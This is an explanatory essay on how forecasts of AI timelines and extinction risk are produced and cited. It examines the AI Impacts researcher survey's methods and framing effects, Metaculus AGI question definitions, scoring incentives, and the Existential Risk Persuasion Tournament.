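# How forecasts are used to justify positions on AI risk and timelines

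## What does it mean to use a forecast to justify a position?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will reach some level of ability, and of how much good or harm will follow. Researchers, forecasting websites, companies and campaign groups publish them, usually as a year or a percentage. Politicians, investors and activists cite them to argue for regulation, funding, a pause in development, or no intervention. A person may change position because of a forecast, or may cite it to persuade others of a position they already held.

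Elmore (2025) describes both in *Enough about AI timelines*, a short forum post from April 2025. She leads PauseAI US, a group that protests and lobbies for an indefinite halt to the development of the most advanced AI models. She has watched people give up projects that would have been most useful around 2029, because they expected advanced AI to arrive sooner, and then spend months looking for something quicker. The forecast changed their decision (for the worse, she thinks). A new estimate rarely changes what she does herself, because she holds that the risk of catastrophe has been "too high and too close" for at least two years. She grants that a good estimate can help with outreach, and gives the example of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A campaigner who uses a forecast like that is persuading an audience with it, though she holds her own view for other reasons.

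*Legitimating use* means citing a forecast to make a position look justified, whether or not the forecast led anyone to that position. A simple test is whether the speaker's position would change if the number doubled or halved. Suppose a minister defends a retraining programme by saying that machines will do most office work within ten years. If the minister would run the same programme, with the same budget and start date, whether the figure were five years or twenty, then the programme doesn't depend on the ten-year figure.

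Someone can fail this test without arguing in bad faith. A homeowner is right to buy fire insurance whether the yearly chance of a fire is one in 500 or one in 1,000. Elmore's argument for a pause is similar. She thinks a good policy should survive changes in the forecast, and that anyone who switches strategy with every new model has picked a fragile one. Disputing the date won't change her mind, so a critic should argue about the threshold or the remedy. The test also works better on a particular decision than on a whole outlook. One reply to her post, for example, pointed out that timing affects whether the current US administration will make the key choices, and so whom a campaigner should talk to.

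People can answer a hypothetical question however they like, so what they say when a forecast actually changes is better evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, reports that the median date AI researchers gave for human-level machines moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Anyone who had cited 2060 as a reason to wait then had less reason to wait, and one can look up whether they said so.

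### The terms, and who produces the numbers

A *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Ideally it is a probability distribution over many years, but people mostly quote its median. One forecaster's *median forecast* is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Half of the probability falls after that year, which is why Elmore complains about people who treat the median as a deadline after which their work won't matter. A group's median can also mean its middle answer, and the people on either side of it may disagree by decades.

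*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is loosely defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but forecasters use different, more precise definitions. Sarma and colleagues review eight, ranging from systems that do most economically valuable work (the version in OpenAI's charter) to "transformative" AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

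Surveys tend to ask about *HLMI*, or high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey used the same term for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. Small changes in the question can also change the forecast a great deal. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for the "full automation of labor", a closely related question about occupations instead of tasks. Someone who wants an early date and someone who wants a late one can therefore both quote the same survey accurately.

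*P(doom)* is slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. Speakers often leave out the period it covers and how bad the disaster has to be. A *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50 percent success rate. This estimate measures an existing system, and it becomes a forecast only when someone extends the trend in such measurements to future systems. A *superforecaster* is a person selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

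Most of the numbers come from a few groups. Academic and nonprofit teams survey AI researchers about when they expect particular milestones. Platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from many volunteers, and panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey chosen experts over several years. Scenario writers work out a possible future as a story, often month by month. AI companies publish expectations about their own technology, and in early 2026 some of their leaders predicted that AGI was one to four years away.

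The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

### How promises attract money and harden into requirements

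Since the early 1990s, scholars in a field they call the sociology of expectations have studied how such statements affect the people who hear them. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the field's basic approach as a shift from looking into the future to looking *at* the future, that is, at how people use a picture of what is coming to gather resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty in the present.

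Researchers in this field often use the word "promise" in a special sense. Nerlich (2017) explains in *Promises, promises, promises* that in everyday speech a promise creates an obligation to do something, whereas in this literature it is closer to potential, as in "a promising student". Her example is a Twitter argument about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. The physicist David Keith had said that geoengineering would be cheap and technically easy, and a sociologist read this as a promise. Keith replied that he wasn't sure what promise he had supposedly made, and in his book a discussion of the dangers immediately follows the passage. So people who see a forecast out of context can take it as a promise, even if its author meant it as a warning or a plain estimate.

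In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly describes how people win support for a promised technology. They first define a problem and present the technology as the solution. They then need legitimacy, which is a reason for others to give up alternatives, and they often get it by creating urgency, claiming that rivals are ahead and latecomers will find no room. They also need credibility, which comes from a good record, well-placed allies and specialists who vouch for the idea. It helps to present progress as a law of nature, because a "law" suggests that nobody can opt out. The standard example is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's 1960s prediction that microchips would keep growing more complex at a geometric rate.

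The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that promises turn into requirements, binding the people who made them once funders and allies have signed up. Van Lente followed this process in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, in the rise of industrial membrane technology and in the international race for high-definition television. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes the process as a cycle. A vision of the future protects a project for a while and gives it room to work. Eventually the project must show a result, which can fall far short of the vision as long as it convinces funders to pay for another round. Audétat adds that some technologies don't complete this cycle and keep receiving money and belief without delivering, as if their backers could put off showing a result forever.

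Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, call expectations *performative*. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is performative because saying it makes a promise rather than describing one. An expectation is performative when stating it helps bring about the future it describes. It does this by attracting investors, regulators and users, giving each a role and committing them to a shared agenda. Moore's law is again the standard example. Chip makers believed the prediction, funded the research that would keep it true, and gave their competitors a reason to do the same.

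In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) use the term *promissory organisations* for intermediaries that routinely produce large numbers of claims about the future and help to shape the market they describe. Their main case is Gartner, a firm that advises buyers of information technology. An English local council was choosing a new customer-management system and asked Gartner about the supplier the council favoured. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised against it. The supplier protested that Gartner had no category for its kind of product, and a second analyst met the company and was impressed. But by then doubts had spread inside the council, which soon dropped the bid. Gartner had influenced the decision by defining which suppliers were serious candidates, without making a prediction that could turn out true or false.

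Pollock and Williams also watched a Gartner analyst review his old predictions in front of more than 200 people. One prediction was that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80 percent of campuses by 2001. Few hands went up when he asked whether this had happened, so he asked instead about courses taught partly online, got a few more hands, and moved on. The audience laughed along, and the misses seem to have done him no harm. By Pollock and Williams's definition, the platforms, panels and scenario groups that issue AI timelines are also promissory organisations. Many of them at least decide in advance how to judge whether a forecast came true, which makes it harder to change the question afterwards.

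### Why gloomy forecasts sell, and how forecasts alter their own outcomes

Audétat argues that by about 2010, promising a bright future no longer helped people raise money for a technology. Promoters of nanotechnology had promised so much that their stories were no longer credible, and stories of disruption held attention better in a crowded media market. His main example is a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who scored 702 US occupations for how easily machines could take them over and estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk. Within months a headline had turned this into "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". A 2014 Pew Research Center canvass of experts, in which job creation balanced job losses, had almost no media impact, and a later OECD estimate put the share of US jobs at risk at 9 percent. Banks and consultancies issued bigger numbers,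 the hype drew investment, and governments felt they had to produce national AI strategies.

The contrast in coverage is good evidence that alarming figures spread further than balanced ones. The evidence for a link to investment is weaker, because neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, were improving quickly in the same years, and investors might have invested without any forecast of lost jobs. Audétat also reconstructs the spread of the 47 percent figure from examples and doesn't measure it. Still, his argument refutes the common assumption that a frightening forecast must be disinterested because it makes the technology look bad, since a machine that could replace half the workforce would also be worth owning.

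The clearest candidate for a self-fulfilling forecast in AI is the claim that AGI is near. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by people at the forefront of AGI development, applies the reasoning of Borup and colleagues to argue that the promise of AGI attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make its fulfilment more likely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that these visions work partly because their authors present them as established fact. *The AGI Mythology*, by critics at the AI Now Institute, describes AGI's promised effects as central to the industry's pitch to investors. It cites a press report from March 2025 that valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded less than a year earlier by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $30 billion. Such money speeds up the work by buying chips and researchers, but nobody can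 say by how much, because we can't observe what would have happened if investors had ignored the forecast.

A self-defeating forecast changes behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. Documented cases in AI are hard to find, but Elmore's warning is plainly meant to be one. If it persuaded governments to halt development and no catastrophe followed, her forecast would look wrong because it had worked. This makes warnings hard to score, and it lets anyone whose warning was simply mistaken claim that it prevented the event. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, recommends conditional wording as a remedy, giving the probability of an outcome "if no action is taken". It also notes that pessimism can make a disaster more likely, because people who think it is certain may give up or grab what they can while there is time.

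Belief can help a forecast come true, but only if what it predicts is possible. Pollock and Williams warn against treating belief as sufficient, since that implies any vision would come true if enough trusted people repeated it. Chip makers could keep Moore's law going only because smaller transistors were physically possible, and confidence in a method of building AI won't make it work.

The sociology of expectations also cannot establish whether a forecast is right. Brown and Michael deliberately set prediction aside to study how people use it. An *interested party*, someone who gains money, influence, reputation or a policy outcome if others believe a forecast, may still be correct. Moore went on to co-found Intel, and few people had more to gain from belief in his prediction, which held for decades. A company executive who needs investors, a campaigner who needs members and a sceptic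 whose reputation depends on AI falling short may also be right. Their interest is a reason to give their forecasts less weight, by an amount that Bayes' rule can help to estimate, but it is not evidence for the opposite forecast.

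## How are surveys of AI researchers made, and what can their numbers support?

Speakers often attribute two figures to "AI researchers": human-level machines by 2047 and a 5 percent chance of human extinction. Both come from one questionnaire, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. In October 2025, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a reply to the survey's critics, still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues cited 2047 as the newest figure from a large expert survey, though it reflected opinions from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

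### Who gets asked, and who pays

For the 2023 round, the team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found about 21,800 names and 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 didn't work. Of the people with a working address, 2,778 (15 percent) answered at least one question.

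The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to open it. It linked to earlier rounds and gave the team's affiliations, so it wasn't perfectly neutral. In 2022 Grace had varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations and found no pattern in who replied that she could distinguish from noise.

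*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts' own page on the survey's method, describes a pilot in which the team offered $50 to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Grace puts the cost at around $100,000.

AI Impacts has taken grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and effort where they do the most good. Many effective altruists have come to see AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The people Grace and colleagues thank for help with the 2023 research include Alexander Berger, who then led Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety groups. These acknowledgments show that the survey comes from a community that already took the danger seriously,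 but they don't prove that either man paid for it, since help with a survey can mean comments on a draft.

Each respondent sees only a random selection of the questions, and most questions go to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents. This lets the team ask more questions while keeping the survey to about 15 minutes per person, and word the same question differently for different people. Only 655 people answered one of the questions about extinction because the team never showed it to the other two thousand, but some critics concluded that those people had refused to answer. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and the rate for the most-skipped question was 90 percent.

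### How three answers become one date

Each respondent to a question about timing supplies three points on a probability curve. Half get three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and, for each, give the number of years within which they think the event has that chance of happening. For HLMI, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half get three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and estimate the probability that the event will happen within each period.

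The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. Let F(t) be the probability that HLMI arrives within t years. They take F from the gamma family, whose shape depends on two parameters, and choose the parameters that minimise the sum of squared gaps:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Finally, they average everyone's curves year by year. The headline date, 2047, is the year when the average reaches 50 percent, so perhaps none of the respondents named it.

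Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, rebuilt this calculation from the raw data. He points out that a curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent. When he used curves that pass exactly through all three points instead, the group result hardly changed.

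The choice of average can matter more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2, 10 and 90 percent. The mean is 34 percent and the median is 10. With a mean, a confident minority raises the curve in the early years, and a few people who expect HLMI very late or never lower it in the later years. Adamczewski prefers the median but says his confidence that it's an improvement is "very low".

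Neither kind of average shows how much the respondents disagree. The narrow band around the main curve in the published graph shows how precisely the team measured the average, which is very precise with 1,714 answers, but a casual reader could easily take it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski also calculated the spread of individual forecasts, after pooling the questions about tasks and occupations. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1 percent chance that machines would be able to do everything by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent.

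### Two wordings, seven decades apart

The largest framing effect in the survey, a change in answers caused by wording or format, is the 69-year gap between respondents' forecasts for HLMI and for the full automation of labour. The HLMI question is about *tasks* and the other is about *occupations*. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that had reached the first milestone should also have reached the second, or be very close to it.

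The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. People asked for the probability that something will happen by a given year consistently give later forecasts than people asked for the year by which it will reach a given probability. The table lists the different dates that the same survey can yield.

| Answers from the 2023 survey | Year in which the probability reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents fill in years | 2040 |
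| HLMI, respondents fill in probabilities | 2057 |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 2047 |
| HLMI and full automation pooled, median (Adamczewski) | 2073 |
| Full automation of labour, both formats combined | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations produce such different dates, but they list several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that machines will take over last. Thinking about a surgeon at work may make automating every job look harder. Respondents may also be imagining employers replacing their staff, although both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues seem to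 have made this last mistake themselves, because their report describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

Anyone who wants to cite the survey fairly should therefore give both dates. Adamczewski looked at the first twenty papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Seven papers is a small sample, and a writer might choose HLMI just because it comes first in the abstract. Whatever the reason, readers of those six papers learn about 2047 but not 2116.

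His remedy is to pool the two sets of answers into one, since people will repeat only one number anyway. He would report a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Giving a range is better than giving one year. Pooling seems worse to me than to him only because it hides the contradiction between the two sets, so a reader who doesn't know about it will trust the answer too much.

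Comparisons between rounds are more reliable, because the team has kept the wording almost identical and any distortion it causes should be similar each time. The combined date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the 2023 survey it became 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation became 48 years earlier, moving from 2164 to 2116. The team had also widened its invitations from two conferences to all six venues, but the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so researchers did come to expect advanced AI sooner. The size of the change is harder to interpret, since the dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys became only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them became later.

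### What does a 5 percent chance of extinction mean?

Every respondent answers two questions about catastrophe. In the first, they assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9. Near the end of the survey, each respondent gets one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the version about future AI advances causing this outcome, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2. In the version that added "within the next 100 years", the median was also 5 percent and the mean was 14.4. In the version about human inability to control advanced AI causing this outcome, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 19.4.

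The third result contradicts the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, but the software assigned them at random, and the 2022 survey produced the same reversal. The slogan that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction comes from the third wording, which only 162 people answered in 2022.

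Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of these questions after the 2023 results came out. Among the researchers who objected to the survey, Thomas Dietterich said its questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. Tim van Erven said the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, and Margaret Mitchell said the survey's list of venues left out researchers who study AI's effects on society.

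Dietterich's objection is only partly right. Half of the respondents rated eleven concerns, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. The question with five outcomes covers good and bad outcomes equally, and 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. The median for the worst outcome was also 5 percent on that question, but the mean was much lower than in the direct questions, so a speaker who quotes "16 percent" is relying on the direct questions' less balanced wording.

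Van Erven's complaint still stands, though specifying a mechanism might not lower the estimates as a sceptic would expect. The version of the question about losing control comes closest to specifying one, and it drew the highest estimates. The question is also vague about the outcome. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction and how much to some other permanent loss of human power, and some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind. The common claim that "researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction" is therefore a misquotation.

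Another study suggests that a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about extinction risks from AI. They showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, this group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude (a factor approaching a million) lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. A drop of that size would turn 5 percent into roughly one in ten or twenty million.

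The difference between the groups, which people often attribute to odds versus percentages, may also come from the examples. The group that answered in odds had read them too, and thinking about lightning may have lowered their answers whatever the format. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, the result has appeared only once, and that it needn't apply to AI researchers, who are used to numbers. She adds that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. If reflection made the risk look tiny, one would also expect respondents who had thought a lot about the subject to give lower figures than the rest, but theirs were similar or slightly higher.

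These are good reasons not to replace 5 percent with one in twenty million, but they don't show that the 5 percent is very precise. Respondents gave the same median for the next hundred years as for all time, and a higher median for part of the risk than for the whole. People tend to answer this way when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" and have to type a number. Grace advises treating the figures as rough estimates. A cost-benefit calculation that multiplies the 5 percent by eight billion lives needs a far more precise figure than that.

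### The people who didn't reply

Non-response bias occurs when the people who answer a survey have different views from those who don't. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the forum post that announced the results, objected in a comment that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

Grace conclusively answers one version of the objection, that unconcerned people started the survey and then gave up in irritation, because 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end. She also tries the worst case, in which everyone who left or skipped the later question was among the least worried, and finds that the median is still 5 percent.

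People who never started the survey are a harder problem. Grace's strongest evidence concerns respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5 percent. Only 10.3 percent of all respondents called the topic a particular interest, so worried activists can't account for the figure. But we still don't know how dismissive researchers who ignored the invitation would have answered. Respondents who had barely considered the question may also have answered 5 percent because a small number seemed polite, not because they had estimated the risk.

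A modest difference between respondents and non-respondents could change the survey's median. On the question with five outcomes, 57.8 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5 percent, but only 15 percent of the people the invitation reached responded. The median for the whole group would fall below 5 percent if fewer than about 49 percent of non-respondents would have given such an answer, which is nine percentage points lower than the share among respondents. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. If all of those would have answered below 5 percent, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then 53 percent of the whole group would still answer 5 percent or above. Under the same assumptions, that share would fall just below half if 16 percent of non-respondents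 stayed away because of their opinions.

The team did compare the groups it could identify. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risks, so their lower response rate shifted the results toward later dates and lower risks. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average author. AI Impacts concludes that seniority made little difference to opinions about risk. That is true for citations, but opinions varied more with years of experience. The share giving at least 5 percent to the worst outcome was 54.4 percent among those with five or more years in their field, 51.4 percent after ten years and 48.0 percent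 after twenty, which means the median for the last group was below 5 percent.

The exact median is therefore fragile and may not support claims about "most AI researchers." A weaker claim doesn't depend on the response rate. About 1,560 people who had recently published at leading AI venues gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Grace says the survey's main value is to refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and 1,560 people are enough to refute it.

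### Funders, venues and the choice of questions

Grace answers the charge that the survey pleases its funders by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to court anyone. She also asks why the team would spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to put it back in. Her reply is convincing as a defence against the accusation of fiddling the results. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published its anonymised data. When Adamczewski applied the team's method to that data, he got nearly the same dates.

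Funders rarely need to influence a survey's answers, because they can choose which projects to support. This survey may have been easy to fund because its donors wanted to know about extinction. The questionnaire reflects that interest. Every respondent got two questions about catastrophe, while only about half were asked to rate misinformation or inequality. It is fair to object to these priorities, but they don't make the answers any less reliable.

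Mitchell makes a similar point about venues. Grace and colleagues show that going from two venues to six made little difference, but all six publish mainly technical work, so we can't tell from the comparison what specialists in AI ethics would have said. Adding those specialists probably wouldn't shift a median taken from thousands of machine-learning researchers. Their absence would matter if someone used the survey to settle which dangers deserve attention, because people who build AI systems have no special knowledge of labour markets or elections.

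### A larger survey with a calmer headline

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say that a few powerful voices dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats, and that they ran the survey to find out whether researchers agreed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent thought the two were roughly equal, and 9 percent saw more risks.

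The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Their own account of the survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gives the answer "Our survey suggests not". The question can't support that answer, because it covers only each researcher's biggest worry. A researcher who names misinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have been in this position. When they rated the eleven concerns, 86 percent thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other item.

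The two surveys agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, more than half of the researchers lean towards optimism. The London team measured what comes to mind first, while AI Impacts measured the probability people give to a disaster described to them.

Grace argues that her method is better. The London survey had a response rate of 4 percent, its organisers chose whom to invite by criteria she finds unclear, and they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She is defending her own work against a rival, but response rates are easy to compare. Anyone who dismisses the AI Impacts results because only 15 percent replied has to dismiss the London results more firmly. The London team also has an interest, because it set out to test whether the loudest voices were unrepresentative.

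### Slower, faster or stop

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). This looks like a large change from 2023, when AI Impacts asked 675 people what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

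Opinion may well have moved that far in three eventful years, but the 2023 question was about AI progress in general and had no option to stop. Frontier development is the work of a few large companies, and a university researcher could easily want those companies to slow down while hoping for faster progress everywhere else. A campaigner who presents the two figures as a trend would need to show that the new survey had a comparable sample and comparable options, and say who paid for it. Without those details, the "more than half" figure is worth following up but does not yet establish what the profession thinks.

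Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Their typical answer was about 10 percent, twice the researchers' median. Kauk warns that these aren't independent judgments, because the models have probably learned from published expert polls and their developers' training choices also affect the answers. Citing the models as a second opinion may therefore count the 2023 respondents' views twice.

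## Are forecasting platforms and expert panels neutral referees?

AI Impacts paid researchers the same amount for answering its survey whether or not their forecasts turned out to be right. Forecasting platforms and panels try to improve on this by recording each forecast with its date, deciding in advance how to judge it, and scoring it once they know the outcome. Some also choose forecasters for their past accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pioneered the study of superforecasters, whom organisers now recruit to answer questions about AI.

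The track record of forecasting platforms and expert panels is a good reason to prefer them to a pundit. But that record comes from questions that closed within about two years, and people now cite these sources on AGI and human extinction, where the important questions are still open.

### Why a score rewards honesty, and when it stops

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster states and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose someone believes an event has probability q but states p. The score they should expect is

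q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, and it is zero when p equals q. Someone who thinks the probability is 30 percent and reports that number has an expected score of 0.21. If they report 10 percent to look calm, their expected score is 0.25.

Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the score. A forecaster who believes 30 percent but reports 10 loses $40 on average, which is enough to notice. If the question resolves in 2100, a forecaster who could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere values that $40 at about one dollar today, and probably won't be alive to collect it. If the question never resolves, the dishonest answer costs nothing, so a forecaster who wants the public to worry more, or less, has no financial reason to answer honestly.

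Extinction is a special case because nobody collects a score after it, so only the futures in which people survive count. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is q but reports p has an expected penalty of (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p is zero, whatever q is. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and in the second half of 2026 its 168 forecasters on that question put the chance at 1 percent. Anyone who cared only about points should have said zero, so the 1 percent depends on people answering sincerely without a reward.

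Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies are hard to find. One remedy is *metaprediction*, in which forecasters predict what other people will say. Organisers can check these predictions much sooner, but doing so rewards forecasters for knowing other people's opinions, which may be wrong.

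### What Metaculus means by AGI

On Metaculus, the median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was 15 April 2030 in early December 2026, from about 1,900 forecasters. Earlier in the second half of the year, the median was November 2030, with the middle 50% of the probability falling between March 2028 and October 2036.

The word "general" needs a definition that a moderator can apply. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, with the same criteria. A single software system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to identify it as a machine. It must also assemble a model car from the instructions when connected to a robot, score highly on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, and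 solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

These tasks are all short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to run a project for a month or replace an accountant. Sarma and colleagues argue that platforms have to define AGI this narrowly to make it checkable, and that the narrower definition probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The model car requirement makes the dates later, though, because software that did all the world's office work wouldn't count until someone also had a capable robot.

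The criteria also accept a credible statement from the developers in place of a public demonstration. A company that wants people to believe it has built AGI could therefore supply the evidence used to judge the forecast correct.

Metaculus also has an easier version, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), posted by the user Anthony. Its tests include a less demanding Turing test, puzzles about ambiguous sentences, the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and an old Atari game. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 2027. A journalist could write "forecasters expect AGI in 2027" or "forecasters expect AGI in 2030" on the same day, and few readers would learn that the dates come from questions with different tests, one involving a model car and the other an Atari game.

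The date for the harder version has also shifted back and forth. It was April 2030 in early 2025, June 2033 that October, and September 2032 in a copy that the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved in March 2026. By December 2026 it was back to April 2030. The question offered good evidence in late 2025 that timelines were getting longer, and good evidence a year later that they were getting shorter, so a speaker who gives only the change since a chosen month can use it to support either claim.

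### Four months of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. For the distant questions, the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting each other's forecasts.

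One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median was 3 percent among experts on AI and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, an eightfold gap that makes almost no difference to the Brier score. Someone who believed the chance was 3 percent but stated 0.38 percent would expect to lose 0.0007 points, or about 70 cents under the payment scheme above, even if the organisers could pay out the next day.

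Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side's arguments materially moved the other in four months. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

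The way the tournament was run may also help explain why participants didn't agree. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained that the work was tedious, that they had to debate in writing with mostly anonymous users, and that replies could take more than a week. One commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that this kind of debate doesn't produce agreement, but weaker evidence that no debate could.

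Disagreement about timelines explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. Only 23 experts answered, so the exact ratio means little, but the two groups clearly still disagreed about what AGI would do.

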